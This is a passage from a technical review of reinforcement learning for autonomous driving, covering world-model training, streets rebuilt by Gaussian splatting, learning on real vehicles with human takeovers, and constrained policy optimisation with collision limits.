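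HUGSIM is a harder test because it runs in closed loop. DrivoR, the first planner in the table, copies human paths.

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Gigapixel | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |
| DriveZero | 78.5 | 47.2 | 16.0 | 28.7 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero with additional scenes | 81.9 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 46.6 |

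No planner scores above 33 on the hard scenes or on the extreme ones, where other vehicles try to cause a collision. DrivoR leads on the extreme scenes partly because it drives fast enough to get away from those vehicles, whereas Gigapixel's student gives way and often gets stuck. The driving score is a poor guide to safety because it doesn't show how fast the planners were driving when they collided. Over the whole benchmark, DrivoR's collisions happened at 5.3 metres per second on average and those of Gigapixel's student at 1.9.

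DriveZero's student never sees the results of its own errors, which seems to have lowered its scores. It did worse on medium and hard scenes than Gigapixel's student, which was trained in closed loop. It also scored lower, 60.8 against 63.5, on the part of the newer NAVSIM test that starts the car from a disturbed position. The additional simulated scenes, which lie outside ordinary driving, raised DriveZero's score on that part to 69.1. The two systems also use different image encoders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

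### Learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts the result of each action, so that a policy can train on predictions instead of in a simulator. *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems that use world models. Think2Drive (2024) trained a policy inside one for CARLA routes full of staged hazards. Raw2Drive (2025) used two, one based on exact positions and one on sensor data, and aligned them so that the first could guide the training of a sensor-based policy.

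Crisp-Drive itself uses only camera images. Its world model summarises the scene at time t in two parts. One is a memory hₜ, which the network computes from the previous state and action:

hₜ = f( hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁ )

The other, zₜ, is a random sample that represents what the memory cannot determine, such as whether the car ahead will brake. The network learns two distributions for zₜ, one that uses the current images and one that does not. Training brings them closer together so that the model can later continue without images. The state must also contain enough information to reconstruct the images and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

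The researchers then freeze the world model and train the policy. From a starting state, the policy chooses an action, the model generates the next state and predicts the reward, and the policy chooses again. PPO improves the policy using these *imagined rollouts*, and GRPO then refines it. Each step needs only a pass through the networks, because there is no need to render streets or simulate vehicle physics.

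Errors build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. If each prediction has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, only about 60% of 50-step rollouts finish without a serious error. Crisp-Drive reduces this buildup by comparing each new prediction with several earlier ones.

RL then makes the remaining errors more harmful, because it searches for whatever earns the highest predicted reward. Suppose ten manoeuvres are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the one that looks best will appear 7.7 points better than it is, and the policy will learn to choose it because of that error. A world model trained on few collisions might predict that other cars will always make room, and the policy would then learn to force its way into gaps. Driving in the original simulator would expose this mistake, but a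 frozen model would not be updated to correct it.

On Bench2Drive, the set of short CARLA routes on which Shi and colleagues also tested CLEAR, Crisp-Drive successfully completed 63.2% of routes. That is 10.5 percentage points more than the best earlier world-model method in the comparison, but less than CLEAR (68.2%) and the imitation model SimLingo (67.3%). Its driving score of 84.1 combines collisions with other infractions, so it does not show how often the car hit something. World models may reduce the resources needed for practice, but they have not yet outperformed imitation on this benchmark.

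#### Generating the camera images

Other world models generate video. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, published in November 2026, produces up to seven matching camera views in real time and can continue for minutes. It receives earlier images and the car's actions or a layout of the road and traffic. It also reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from the recorded images and uses the reconstruction as a reference, so that a building keeps its shape as the car passes. During policy training, the model generates the next images after each action, and the policy reacts to them.

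Its developers had to add dangerous situations to the training data because ordinary driving videos contain very few crashes. A model trained only on such videos has little basis for predicting what an impact or an emergency stop looks like. The team provoked some of these situations by changing the behaviour of the car, or of a nearby vehicle, on existing CARLA routes. It also used a video generator to add hazards, bad weather and physical interactions to 10,000 ordinary driving clips. The team checked the instructions for plausible reaction times and braking distances, then reviewed the videos by hand.

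The world model now learns about crashes largely from other simulators and video generators. This fills a gap, but the model can reproduce their mistakes. The developers tested the policy on 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, where other road users do not react to the car. The test therefore cannot show whether the policy has learned to rely on other road users being unrealistically accommodating.

Generated video also lacks the reward that RL needs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that many world models work at the pixel level, while training needs information about safety, progress, interaction and traffic rules. A separate program has to recognise a collision or a red light in the generated images. The policy can then exploit errors in both that program and the video.

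### RAD: streets rebuilt from recordings

A reconstruction of a real street avoids some of these problems because its appearance and layout come from measurements. The usual technique, *3D Gaussian splatting*, represents a scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. A computer can then render the street from positions the recording car never occupied. Vehicles have their own blobs, so a program can move them separately.

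Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, were the first to train an end-to-end policy by RL in streets rebuilt in this way. They started from 2,000 hours of human driving and proceeded in three stages:

1. The image layers learn to recognise lanes, signals and other road users from labelled recordings.
2. The planning layers learn to imitate the human drivers, to avoid an unstable cold start.
3. The policy drives through 3,968 reconstructed scenes with dense traffic. PPO updates alternate with further imitation of the recordings.

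Every half second, the policy chooses one sideways and one forward movement from fixed lists. The episode ends with a penalty if the car hits a moving or stationary object, or strays too far from the human driver's path in position or direction.

RAD collided in 8.9% of 337 separate test scenes, or about 30, while the best competing imitation method collided in 27.0%, or about 91. RAD's own network without RL collided in 22.9%, which is the better baseline for judging what RL contributed. RL without further imitation had a collision rate of 14.3%. Four RL updates for every imitation update gave the best rate, 8.9%, and a ratio of eight to one gave 12.5%. The researchers compared these ratios on the same test scenes, so 8.9% is probably a little optimistic.

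This improvement depended on four training terms added to PPO. When Gao and colleagues removed them, the collision rate rose to 24.9%, no better than imitation. After a bad episode, these terms make braking more likely if the collision was ahead, and steering to the right more likely if an obstacle was on the left. Roach's exploration term served a similar purpose, and in both cases much of the success depended on guidance that people had written into the training.

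One piece of this advice makes the policy more likely to accelerate if another vehicle hits the car from behind. But as with BC-SAC, a replayed vehicle may hit the car only because the car is no longer where the human was, for example after braking earlier. Training can therefore discourage caution. The test scenes also replay their traffic, so they have the same flaw.

Gao and colleagues end an episode when the policy strays too far from the recorded human route, because the images become noisy there. This limits what the policy can explore. It can learn to brake earlier or keep more distance, but it gets little practice at taking a different lane or recovering from a large error. The technique also renders pedestrians' moving bodies less well than rigid vehicles.

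### World Engine: making more of rare events

*World Engine* (2026) adds traffic that reacts, and concentrates practice on scenes in which the policy fails. It has four stages.

1. **Find failures.** An imitation policy plans a path for each recorded scene. If that path would hit something or leave the road, the scene goes on a list.
2. **Rebuild the scenes.** Gaussian splatting turns each listed scene into a street through which the car can drive.
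3. **Vary the traffic.** A second network generates new movements for the surrounding road users. It starts from random paths and removes the noise step by step, taking account of the map and the car's plan. The researchers can set a destination for a vehicle, for example to make it cut in, or steer the process towards near-collisions.
4. **Train the policy.** RL rewards safety, progress and comfort, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. Ordinary recordings stay in the training data so that the policy keeps its everyday skills.

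In the public version, based on nuPlan, the first stage found 5,340 difficult scenes, and the system produced 31,508 training frames from them. RL on these frames took 11 hours, after 179 hours of imitation training on eight H100 GPUs. The test used 288 rare scenes of four seconds each. Success means avoiding a collision and staying on the road, and progress is scored out of 100.

| Training after imitation | Success | Progress |
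|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| RL on ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| RL on recordings of rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| RL on generated scenes without closed-loop driving | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| RL on closed-loop driving, without generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Complete system | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The failure rate fell from 26% to 11%. Because the researchers chose test scenes in which such policies tend to fail, some of the improvement could have come from chance, but the same was true for the versions trained on recordings, and they did not improve. The difference came from practice in scenes where the policy's actions had consequences, together with more varied traffic.

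The progress column shows that, without closed-loop driving, the policy achieved much of its safety by hardly moving. Adding generated traffic to closed-loop driving raised success by 11 percentage points but lowered progress by 9 points, so part of that gain may also come from slower driving.

The team estimates that imitation alone would need at least ten times as much recorded driving to match the result. That figure is extrapolated well beyond the data, since the largest imitation run used only about twice as many scenes as the policy that received the RL training.

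Huawei applied the method to its commercial driver-assistance system, which had already learned from 80,000 hours of driving. The additional training took 15,000 processor-hours, compared with 40,000 for the original imitation training. It reduced collisions in Huawei's own simulator by the following amounts:

| Test scenes | Type of collision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | With the vehicle cutting in | −45.5% |
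| 1,206 rare interactions | At junctions | −24.1% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | With pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| 10,986 ordinary scenes | With moving objects | −13.2% |
| 10,986 ordinary scenes | With fixed objects | −20.0% |

The project website of Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gives 45.5% as the overall reduction in collisions, but the paper's detailed results give that figure only for cut-ins. The improvement for pedestrians and cyclists was about a third as large. This is consistent with the researchers' own statement that their traffic model does not yet reproduce the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists well. The road test covered only about 200 km, far too little to measure a crash rate.

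World Engine is also limited by its recordings. The first stage can find a type of failure only if the situation occurs in the data, so a road layout or a kind of behaviour that no car has recorded never becomes a training scene. As in RAD, the images deteriorate when the car moves far from the recorded path. The developers also tried repeating the process, searching for new failures after each round of training, but several rounds tended to make the nuPlan policy, which has 58 million parameters, unstable. They suspect that a network of this size cannot learn new corrections without losing earlier skills, and have not yet established whether a larger one could.

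## Learning on a real vehicle with a human ready to take over

Real streets have debris, bad weather and pedestrians who react to the car, all of which simulators leave out or imitate poorly. But mistakes there can injure people, so researchers who train a policy on a physical vehicle keep a person ready to take over. A takeover protects the car and signals that the policy made a mistake. Newer methods also use the person's driving as an example of what the policy should have done.

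### Early trials: a test track and a private road

Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, used RL without a simulator to teach a robot car to steer. According to Nikolov's later German student report, *Maschinelles Lernen zur Steuerungsoptimierung eines autonomen Fahrzeugs*, the car drove at up to 9 metres per second (32 km/h), and after 16 minutes it could stay within half a metre of its intended path for a full lap of the test track.

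The policy controlled only the steering, and its input was five numbers: the distance from the path, how fast that distance was changing, the car's speed, and its errors in heading and rate of turn. The learning method stored every state s, steering action a and next state s′, and repeatedly trained a network on the whole collection. The training target was

Q(s, a) = c(s, a, s′) + min_b Q(s′, b)

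where c is the cost of being off the path and Q estimates the total cost to come. Such thorough reuse of a small, informative input helps explain why 16 minutes were enough.

Nikolov also used the method on a one-tenth scale model car, which learned to steer in three minutes at about 1 metre per second. His design keeps exploration close to the steering angle a conventional path follower would choose, so the car doesn't leave its lane during training.

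Deep RL from camera images came to a real car in 2018. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, worked at Wayve, a British company, and used a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car that weighs 500 kg. Riedmiller's car had followed a GPS path in an area without obstacles, whereas the Twizy had to find the road in a camera image. It trained on 250 metres of private road. Each episode ran as follows:

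1. The safety driver put the car in the middle of the lane and started the episode.
2. Ten times a second, the policy received one camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and target speed. The algorithm was DDPG, with slowly drifting exploration noise.
3. The episode ended when the driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h.
4. The driver returned the car to the lane, which took about 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the on-board computer updated the network 250 times in about 25 seconds.

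The reward was forward speed, so the return, ignoring the discount, was the distance the car drove before a takeover. Nobody had to label lanes or write rules. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the safety driver could end the episode and delete it from training, so the policy never learned to share the road.

The team compared a network that learned directly from pixels with one that learned from a short list of numbers produced by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. They trained the autoencoder on images from five episodes of random driving. The table gives the best result for each version on the same 250 metres.

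| Policy | Training episodes | Distance in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 | 22.7 |
| RL from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 | 143.2 |
| RL from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 | – |

Each training episode ended with at most one takeover, so the RL policy trained from pixels needed at most 35 takeovers to learn, and the other RL policy at most 11. The car drove 299 metres while training from pixels, averaging less than 9 metres per episode, hardly further than with random actions. Even at 5 km/h, that distance takes under four minutes, so most of the 37 minutes of training went into returning the car and updating the network.

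The experiment showed that a camera-based policy can start with random weights on a real car and learn something useful quickly enough for a human driver to supervise the training. It measured reliability only roughly, because a policy that needs a takeover every 83 metres on average still has about a 5% chance of covering 250 metres without one, if its errors are independent. The team also tested the car on the road where it had trained. The training times exclude earlier work in a simulator with randomly generated country roads, where the team chose the learning rate, the amount of noise and other settings.

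### Why this does not carry over to city streets

Wayve's reward did not depend on reaching a destination. Kendall and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn across traffic in Britain. Wayve's policy had no opportunity to avoid such turns because the road it drove on had no junctions.

The policy also treated a single image as a complete description of the situation. That works for an empty lane, but one image does not show whether a cyclist is moving or how fast an oncoming van is approaching. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten decisions a second, a reward three seconds away counts only 4% as much as an immediate one, although a driver turning across traffic has to plan further ahead than that.

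The most serious obstacle is that takeovers become less frequent as the policy improves, which Kendall and colleagues expected to weaken the training signal. With one takeover every 10 metres, it takes 300 metres of driving to collect 30 marked mistakes. With one every 10 km, it takes 300 km, or 15 hours at 20 km/h. With one every 1,000 km, it takes 1,500 hours at the same speed, and those 30 mistakes might involve 30 different situations.

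### Returning the car to the start

After each training episode on a real road, someone has to drive the car back to the start, whereas a simulator can reset it automatically. Lee, Kwon and Seo (2024) tried to automate this work in *Autonomous Algorithm for Training Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Human Intervention*. They tested their method only in the CARLA simulator, on a detour around an obstacle, three kinds of junction without working signals, and a roundabout.

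Their program ends an episode when the situation becomes too unfamiliar. To measure familiarity, it uses two networks that receive a bird's-eye drawing of the scene. The first, f, has fixed random weights. The second, f̂, learns to predict the first network's output in scenes that the policy has visited. The prediction error

e(s) = ‖ f̂(s) − f(s) ‖

is small in familiar scenes and usually large in new ones. Once it exceeds a threshold, a rule-based driver takes the car to the destination and then to a new starting point. The program chooses starting points from which the remaining route is neither too familiar nor too strange. As the policy gains experience, it keeps control for longer.

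The table compares the number of times a person would have had to reset the car during training.

| Task | Reset after every episode | Rule-based return only | Complete method | Success, reset every episode | Success, complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 600 | 109 | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| Three-way junction | 600 | 129 | 85 | 86% | 85% |
| Four-way junction | 600 | 144 | 104 | 87% | 87% |
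| Five-way junction | 600 | 75 | 54 | 94% | 94% |
| Roundabout | 500 | 73 | 47 | 96% | 95% |

Most of the saving comes from the rule-based driver. This driver also already solves much of the driving problem, because the method requires a conventional system that can drive the return route safely. The RL policy chose only among actions such as go, crawl and stop, and it received predicted paths for the surrounding vehicles.

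The remaining resets matter for safety because they include collisions. A familiar scene can also be dangerous, as when a child runs out from behind a parked van that the policy may have passed a hundred times. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using novelty to decide when to end an episode, and suggest measures of uncertainty as an alternative.

### Learning from what the human does

At Wayve, a takeover ended the episode, so the policy learned that something had gone wrong but not what to do instead. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) later introduced HACO, a method that lets the human drive out of the difficulty and uses those actions in training. HACO needs no reward function.

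A person watches the car drive in a simulator with their hands on a steering wheel, and can take control at any time. In each step of a takeover, the program records the policy's proposed action aₙ and the human's action aₕ. It uses them in three ways:

- **Preference.** Training raises the critic's score for aₕ and lowers it for aₙ. Updates of the usual kind, but without a reward, then spread these scores to the moments before the takeover.
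- **Exploration.** As in SAC, the policy earns a bonus for varied actions, so it keeps exploring where the human allows it.
- **Fewer takeovers.** A second critic predicts the cost of future takeovers, and the policy learns to keep this cost low.

The takeover cost applies only to the first step of each takeover:

C = 1 − (aₙ · aₕ) / (‖aₙ‖ ‖aₕ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. If the policy steers left and accelerates while the human steers equally hard to the right and brakes equally hard, the cost is 2, the maximum. If the human takes over late, after the policy has begun to brake, the actions might be aₙ = (0.2, −0.9) and aₕ = (0, −1), where the first number is steering and the second is acceleration. The cost is then only 0.02, so the policy receives almost no penalty for a correct action.

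When the researchers charged a fixed cost of 1 for every takeover, the policy learned to stay parked. They attribute this to the human reacting too late, which penalised the wrong actions. When they removed the takeover cost, the policy drove straight towards the edge of the road. During training, this had made the human take over, and the critic gave high scores to what followed. Neither version completed any test route. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, warn that a policy can become similarly dependent on an automatic controller that intervenes often.

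#### How much safer was the training?

The next table shows results from MetaDrive, on roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The input was distances like those from a laser scanner, plus the car's own motion and its route. HG-DAgger and IWR also let a human take over, but they train the policy only to copy the human. IWR gives the human's corrections extra weight.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Success on new roads |
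|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% |
| SAC | 1 million | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |

SAC had about 92 times as many collisions in training as HACO and reached about the same final success rate. Most of the difference comes from HACO's shorter training run, since SAC had only about 2.8 times as many collisions per step. The per-step ratio probably understates how much HACO reduced collisions early in training, because SAC's average includes many steps by a policy that had already learned to drive.

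The human drove for 8,316 of HACO's 30,000 steps, or 28%. One person took part in each experiment, and the team ran HACO three times but each of the other two takeover methods only once. HACO's policy learned to drive rather timidly, because the humans usually slowed the car to get it out of danger.

The 30 collisions happened in about 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, even though a person was watching with both hands on the wheel. Some involved only cones, and a simulator screen shows less than a driver sees from a real car. Still, this rate would be unacceptable on a street. Li, Peng and Zhou also prove that the human's protection bounds the safety violations in training, but the strength of that bound depends on how vigilant the human is and how well they drive.

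The policy learned much more from frequent, short takeovers than from rare, long ones. Success on new roads was 83% with the former and 40% with the latter, though this comparison also depends on very few runs. In Wayve's simulator tests, ending episodes early also produced better policies. Drivers therefore teach the policy best by intervening at the first sign of trouble, which takes constant attention.

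### H-DSAC on campus roads

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of training to a physical vehicle among real road users. Its method, H-DSAC, labels the human's action with a value of +1 and the rejected action with −1. The critic predicts a distribution of values, with a mean and a spread, and learns to match these labels. As in HACO, updates without a reward carry the values back to earlier situations. If γ is 0.99, an action ten steps before one worth +1 receives a value of about 0.9, ignoring the bonus for varied actions.

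The vehicle was an uncrewed ground vehicle with lidar, cameras and radar. It learned on the roads of Tianjin University, where pedestrians, bicycles and cars passed at random. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which comes to 2.8 hours, although Li, Wang and colleagues describe it as about two. They report this progression:

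| Training steps | Behaviour on the training route |
|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | Largely random driving with frequent takeovers |
| 10,000–40,000 | Fewer takeovers, but unsteady speed |
| About 50,000 | Takeovers rise again when the team adds encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and cars |
| About 60,000 | Takeovers fall again |
| 80,000 | The vehicle completes the route on its own |

The trained vehicle stopped for a crossing pedestrian. On a second route, not seen in training, it passed a stationary car and crossed a busy junction. These situations were much more complex than Wayve's empty lane. But the researchers report only how the takeover rate changed, not the vehicle's speed or the total number of takeovers, so readers cannot work out how often it would have hit something without the driver. A few successes also show little about rare failures.

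A separate system detected obstacles with lidar and converted them into 240 distances. The policy received these distances, its position in the lane and its next 30 route points, so it did not have to learn perception. The result therefore provides little evidence about learning to drive from raw camera images on a real street.

Li, Wang and colleagues also ran H-DSAC in MetaDrive, where it had 32 collisions in 50,000 steps. SAC had 7,940 in a million steps, so H-DSAC's collision rate was about 12 times lower. SAC crashed only about a third as often in the HACO experiments as it did in this comparison. The measured benefit of a human therefore depends heavily on the scenes and settings used.

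A person driving without a learned policy in the same simulator had 23 collisions while recording 50,000 steps. H-DSAC, with a human supervising, crashed only about 40% more often. Some of the collisions in these experiments therefore probably happened because the simulated roads were hard for the human to drive, not because the human failed to take over in time.

### TakeVLA: repeating the dangerous moment in simulation

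A takeover shows the policy only one way out of a dangerous situation. The policy could learn more by trying several, but that would be too dangerous on a real road. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuild the scene of each takeover in a simple simulator and let the policy practise there. Their system, TakeVLA, starts from the imitation model SimLingo, which produces a short explanation before it plans a path.

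The experiments took place entirely in CARLA, and the supervisor was a rule-based program with exact knowledge of the scene. It takes over for 2.5 seconds in any of three situations:

- The car should slow down behind another vehicle but has not done so for half a second.
- A collision is less than one second away at the current speed and direction.
- The car is stuck in traffic because it has missed chances to change lanes.

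The model then learns to copy the supervisor's driving during the takeover. There is no corrected driving to copy for the one second before the takeover, so for that second the model learns to produce a warning, such as an instruction to stop. Because the model's words influence its path, this should make it react earlier.

The last part is RL. From the moment in question, the policy proposes eight responses, and the simulator plays each one forward for two seconds. Each simulated step is worth

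r = −d − 30c

where d is the distance from the path the supervisor took, and c is 1 if the car overlaps another road user and 0 otherwise. The policy then learns from these rewards through GRPO with a KL penalty.

The next table shows how results on Bench2Drive changed as the team added each part. The time to collision is an average over the road users ahead that the car was approaching.

| Version | Driving score | Route success | Time to collision |
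|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Copying takeovers | 86.22 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| With clearer explanations | 86.73 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| With warnings before the takeover | 87.25 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| With RL in rebuilt scenes | 87.79 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |
| After three rounds of the whole process | 89.72 | 73.7% | 8.08 s |

Copying takeovers produced nearly half of the first round's gain in driving score, and RL in the rebuilt scenes added about half a point. The researchers don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller gains may be partly due to chance. Repeating the process produced a larger gain than any single addition. Each round collected about 50,000 new samples from situations that the latest policy handled poorly. Takeover samples worked best when they made up a fifth of the training mix. The score and success rate were lowest when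 takeover samples replaced all the ordinary driving.

As in RAD, the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements, though this matters less over two seconds than in a long episode. The reward also favours the supervisor's solution, so the policy is not entirely free to find a better one. TakeVLA's developers suspect that later rounds improved time to collision only slightly because the supervisor can see hazards that the front camera cannot.

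A human driver would make a less reliable supervisor than this program. People take over late, choose different responses and sometimes intervene unnecessarily. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains an end-to-end policy on these imperfect takeovers. RLIF, a robotics method described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), uses only the fact that a human stepped in. It turns the start of each takeover into a negative reward, so the human's own actions do not have to be nearly ideal.

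### How much protection can a driver give?

A safety driver has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act and reach the controls. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds and the car then brakes at 7 m/s². The last column of the table instead shows how long a car 1.8 metres wide, in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, takes to reach the lane marking if the policy turns it 5 degrees away from the direction of the road.

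| Speed | Distance before the driver acts | Braking distance | Total | Time to reach the lane marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4.2 m | 0.6 m | 4.7 m | 3.5 s |
| 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 5.0 m | 17.5 m | 1.2 s |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 34.6 m | 0.7 s |

At Wayve's limit of 10 km/h, the safety driver has time to watch a mistake develop and can still stop within about 5 metres. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres before the driver reacts, and by then may already be in the oncoming lane. No road-testing rule for safety drivers can remove this delay.

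Exploration makes the safety driver's job harder, because a sudden movement of the wheel that would suggest a fault in a conventional system may be deliberate noise that will soon fade. Kendall and colleagues had to choose their noise with the driver in mind. Small deviations that quickly return to the policy's own action are easier to anticipate, but larger ones cover more of what the car can do.

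A driver could compensate by taking over earlier, but then the policy gets less practice in the situations it most needs to learn. If the driver steps in whenever an oncoming car appears, the policy will never have to judge a gap.

#### Attention when little goes wrong

Takeovers also become rarer as the policy improves, so the driver spends longer watching a car that seems to need no help. Two quantities determine how many errors get past the driver:

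uncaught errors per km = dangerous errors per km × share that the driver misses

Suppose the policy makes one dangerous error per kilometre and the driver misses 1% of them, so one error gets through every 100 km. If each of these caused a crash, the car would crash about 250 times as often as human drivers do in San Francisco, by the rate given earlier. If training then cut the policy's dangerous errors to one every 100 km, an equally attentive driver would let one through every 10,000 km. But if the driver has relaxed and misses 10%, one gets through every 1,000 km. Most of the safety gained from training could be lost like this without any worrying change in the takeover rate. A missed error that ends harmlessly is not recorded as a takeover, so an inattentive driver can make the policy look better.

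How quickly the driver's attention declines in such training is an open question. Neither the Wayve experiment nor the one in Tianjin measured the driver's reaction time or alertness. Both lasted at most a few hours, and many takeovers at the start kept the driver busy. The 1% and 10% figures above are therefore assumptions.

The HACO experiments give some indirect evidence about the opposite problem, too much work. Li, Peng and Zhou designed the method to reduce takeovers because tired people give late or wrong feedback. Their sessions lasted about an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours afterwards. Even so, mistimed takeovers seem to have been common enough to ruin training when every takeover carried the same penalty. A fleet that trained around the clock on this schedule would need at least four people for each car.

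One response is to automate the supervision. *UniIntervene++* describes a learned agent for robots that decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a human as a backstop. But that agent also has to learn, and it can miss the same rare situations as the policy. In the *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) trial, an uncrewed vehicle started from 24 human demonstrations and continued learning on obstacle courses with an automatic safety filter, which avoids the problem of human fatigue.

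## Safety limits written into the training objective

A safety driver can stop a dangerous trial, but must watch every minute of training. Developers can instead build protection into the learning algorithm by setting a limit on how much harm the policy may cause and training it to drive as well as possible within that limit.

Ordinary rewards already discourage crashes through penalties, but the right size for a penalty is hard to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran well but left the safe area. With a weight of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward. A limit such as "one collision in a hundred drives" is easier to choose than a penalty weight because its meaning is plain.

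### Separate totals for reward and cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* is the decision problem from the first section with a second number at each step. Besides the reward rₜ there is a cost cₜ, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The task is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C(π) = E[ Σ cₜ ] is the expected cost of an episode, and d is the limit. Most driving studies turn this into a single objective, the *Lagrangian*:

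L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it, so the price goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down while it stays below. Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode and λ currently stands at 50. One round runs as follows:

1. The policy drives 1,000 episodes and has 30 collisions, an average cost of 0.03.
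2. The program sets λ to max( 0, λ + η(0.03 − 0.01) ). With a step size η of 500, λ rises from 50 to 60.
3. Two critics, one for reward and one for cost, estimate the advantages A_R and A_C of each action.
4. PPO updates the policy as usual, but with A_R − λA_C as the advantage.

Pulling into a narrow gap might earn 1 point more than waiting but add 0.018 expected collisions. With the old penalty of 50 points per collision, its combined advantage was 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With the new penalty of 60, it is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, so the update now makes the manoeuvre less likely.

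However, the 30 collisions came first, because λ rises only when the measured cost exceeds the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, point out that common driving benchmarks record a cost only on impact, and that PPO-Lagrangian, the method just described, adjusts λ only after the episodes are over. The cost critic can learn to predict a collision some seconds ahead, but only by training on earlier collisions.

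Starting with a high multiplier does not solve this. When Achiam and colleagues set the initial multiplier to 1,000 in two simple tasks, the robot kept to the limit but earned much less reward. In the circle task, with the multiplier starting at zero, the four-legged robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its constraint cost then grew faster than the multiplier could.

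The multiplier can also overshoot. An untrained policy that crashes in every episode exceeds the limit by 0.99, which in the example would raise λ from 0 to 495 in one round. With a penalty that large, the policy may do best to stay parked. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) attributes swings in the driving cost and safety of two Lagrangian methods to such rapid growth, though from a single training run of each. With a limit of zero, λ can never come back down after overshooting, because the measured cost can't fall below the limit.

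### A limit on every update

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, and not just the last one. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), picks the new policy π′ that promises the most reward under two conditions:

J_C(π) + E[ A_C ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL( π′ ‖ π ) ≤ δ

The left side of the first condition predicts the new policy's cost from driving that the old policy π has already done. This prediction holds only if both policies meet similar situations, so the second condition keeps the policies close together. CPO also computes a new multiplier for each update, so it does not have to build up over several rounds of collisions.

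The paper proves that the cost after an update is at most

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term comes to about 1,400ε. If there is one state in which the new policy's actions add 0.01 expected collisions, the bound allows 14 collisions per episode above the limit. An episode that ends at the first collision cannot contain more than one, so here the guarantee excludes nothing. Bringing the excess down to 0.01 would take a δ about two million times smaller, and the policy would then hardly change from one update to the next.

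In practice even this bound does not strictly hold, because CPO solves a simplified version of the problem. It estimates the costs from a sample of episodes, treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights, and approximates the KL condition by a quadratic. A final check shrinks the step until the sampled estimates meet the conditions, but those estimates can be wrong. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO leaves the reward out of that update and only reduces the cost. This matters for the cold start, since a driving policy with random weights normally begins far outside any reasonable limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) instead handles such cases by improving the reward first and then moving the policy back towards the permitted set.

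On simulated robots, CPO worked much better than the worst-case formula suggests. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest tasks and close to it in the others, whereas a Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update often overshot or undershot. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by counting a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state towards the cost.

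### What "safe" can mean

Suppose a method keeps the car at exactly its limit of 0.01 collisions per episode throughout training. Over 100,000 episodes, the car will have about 1,000 collisions without exceeding that limit.

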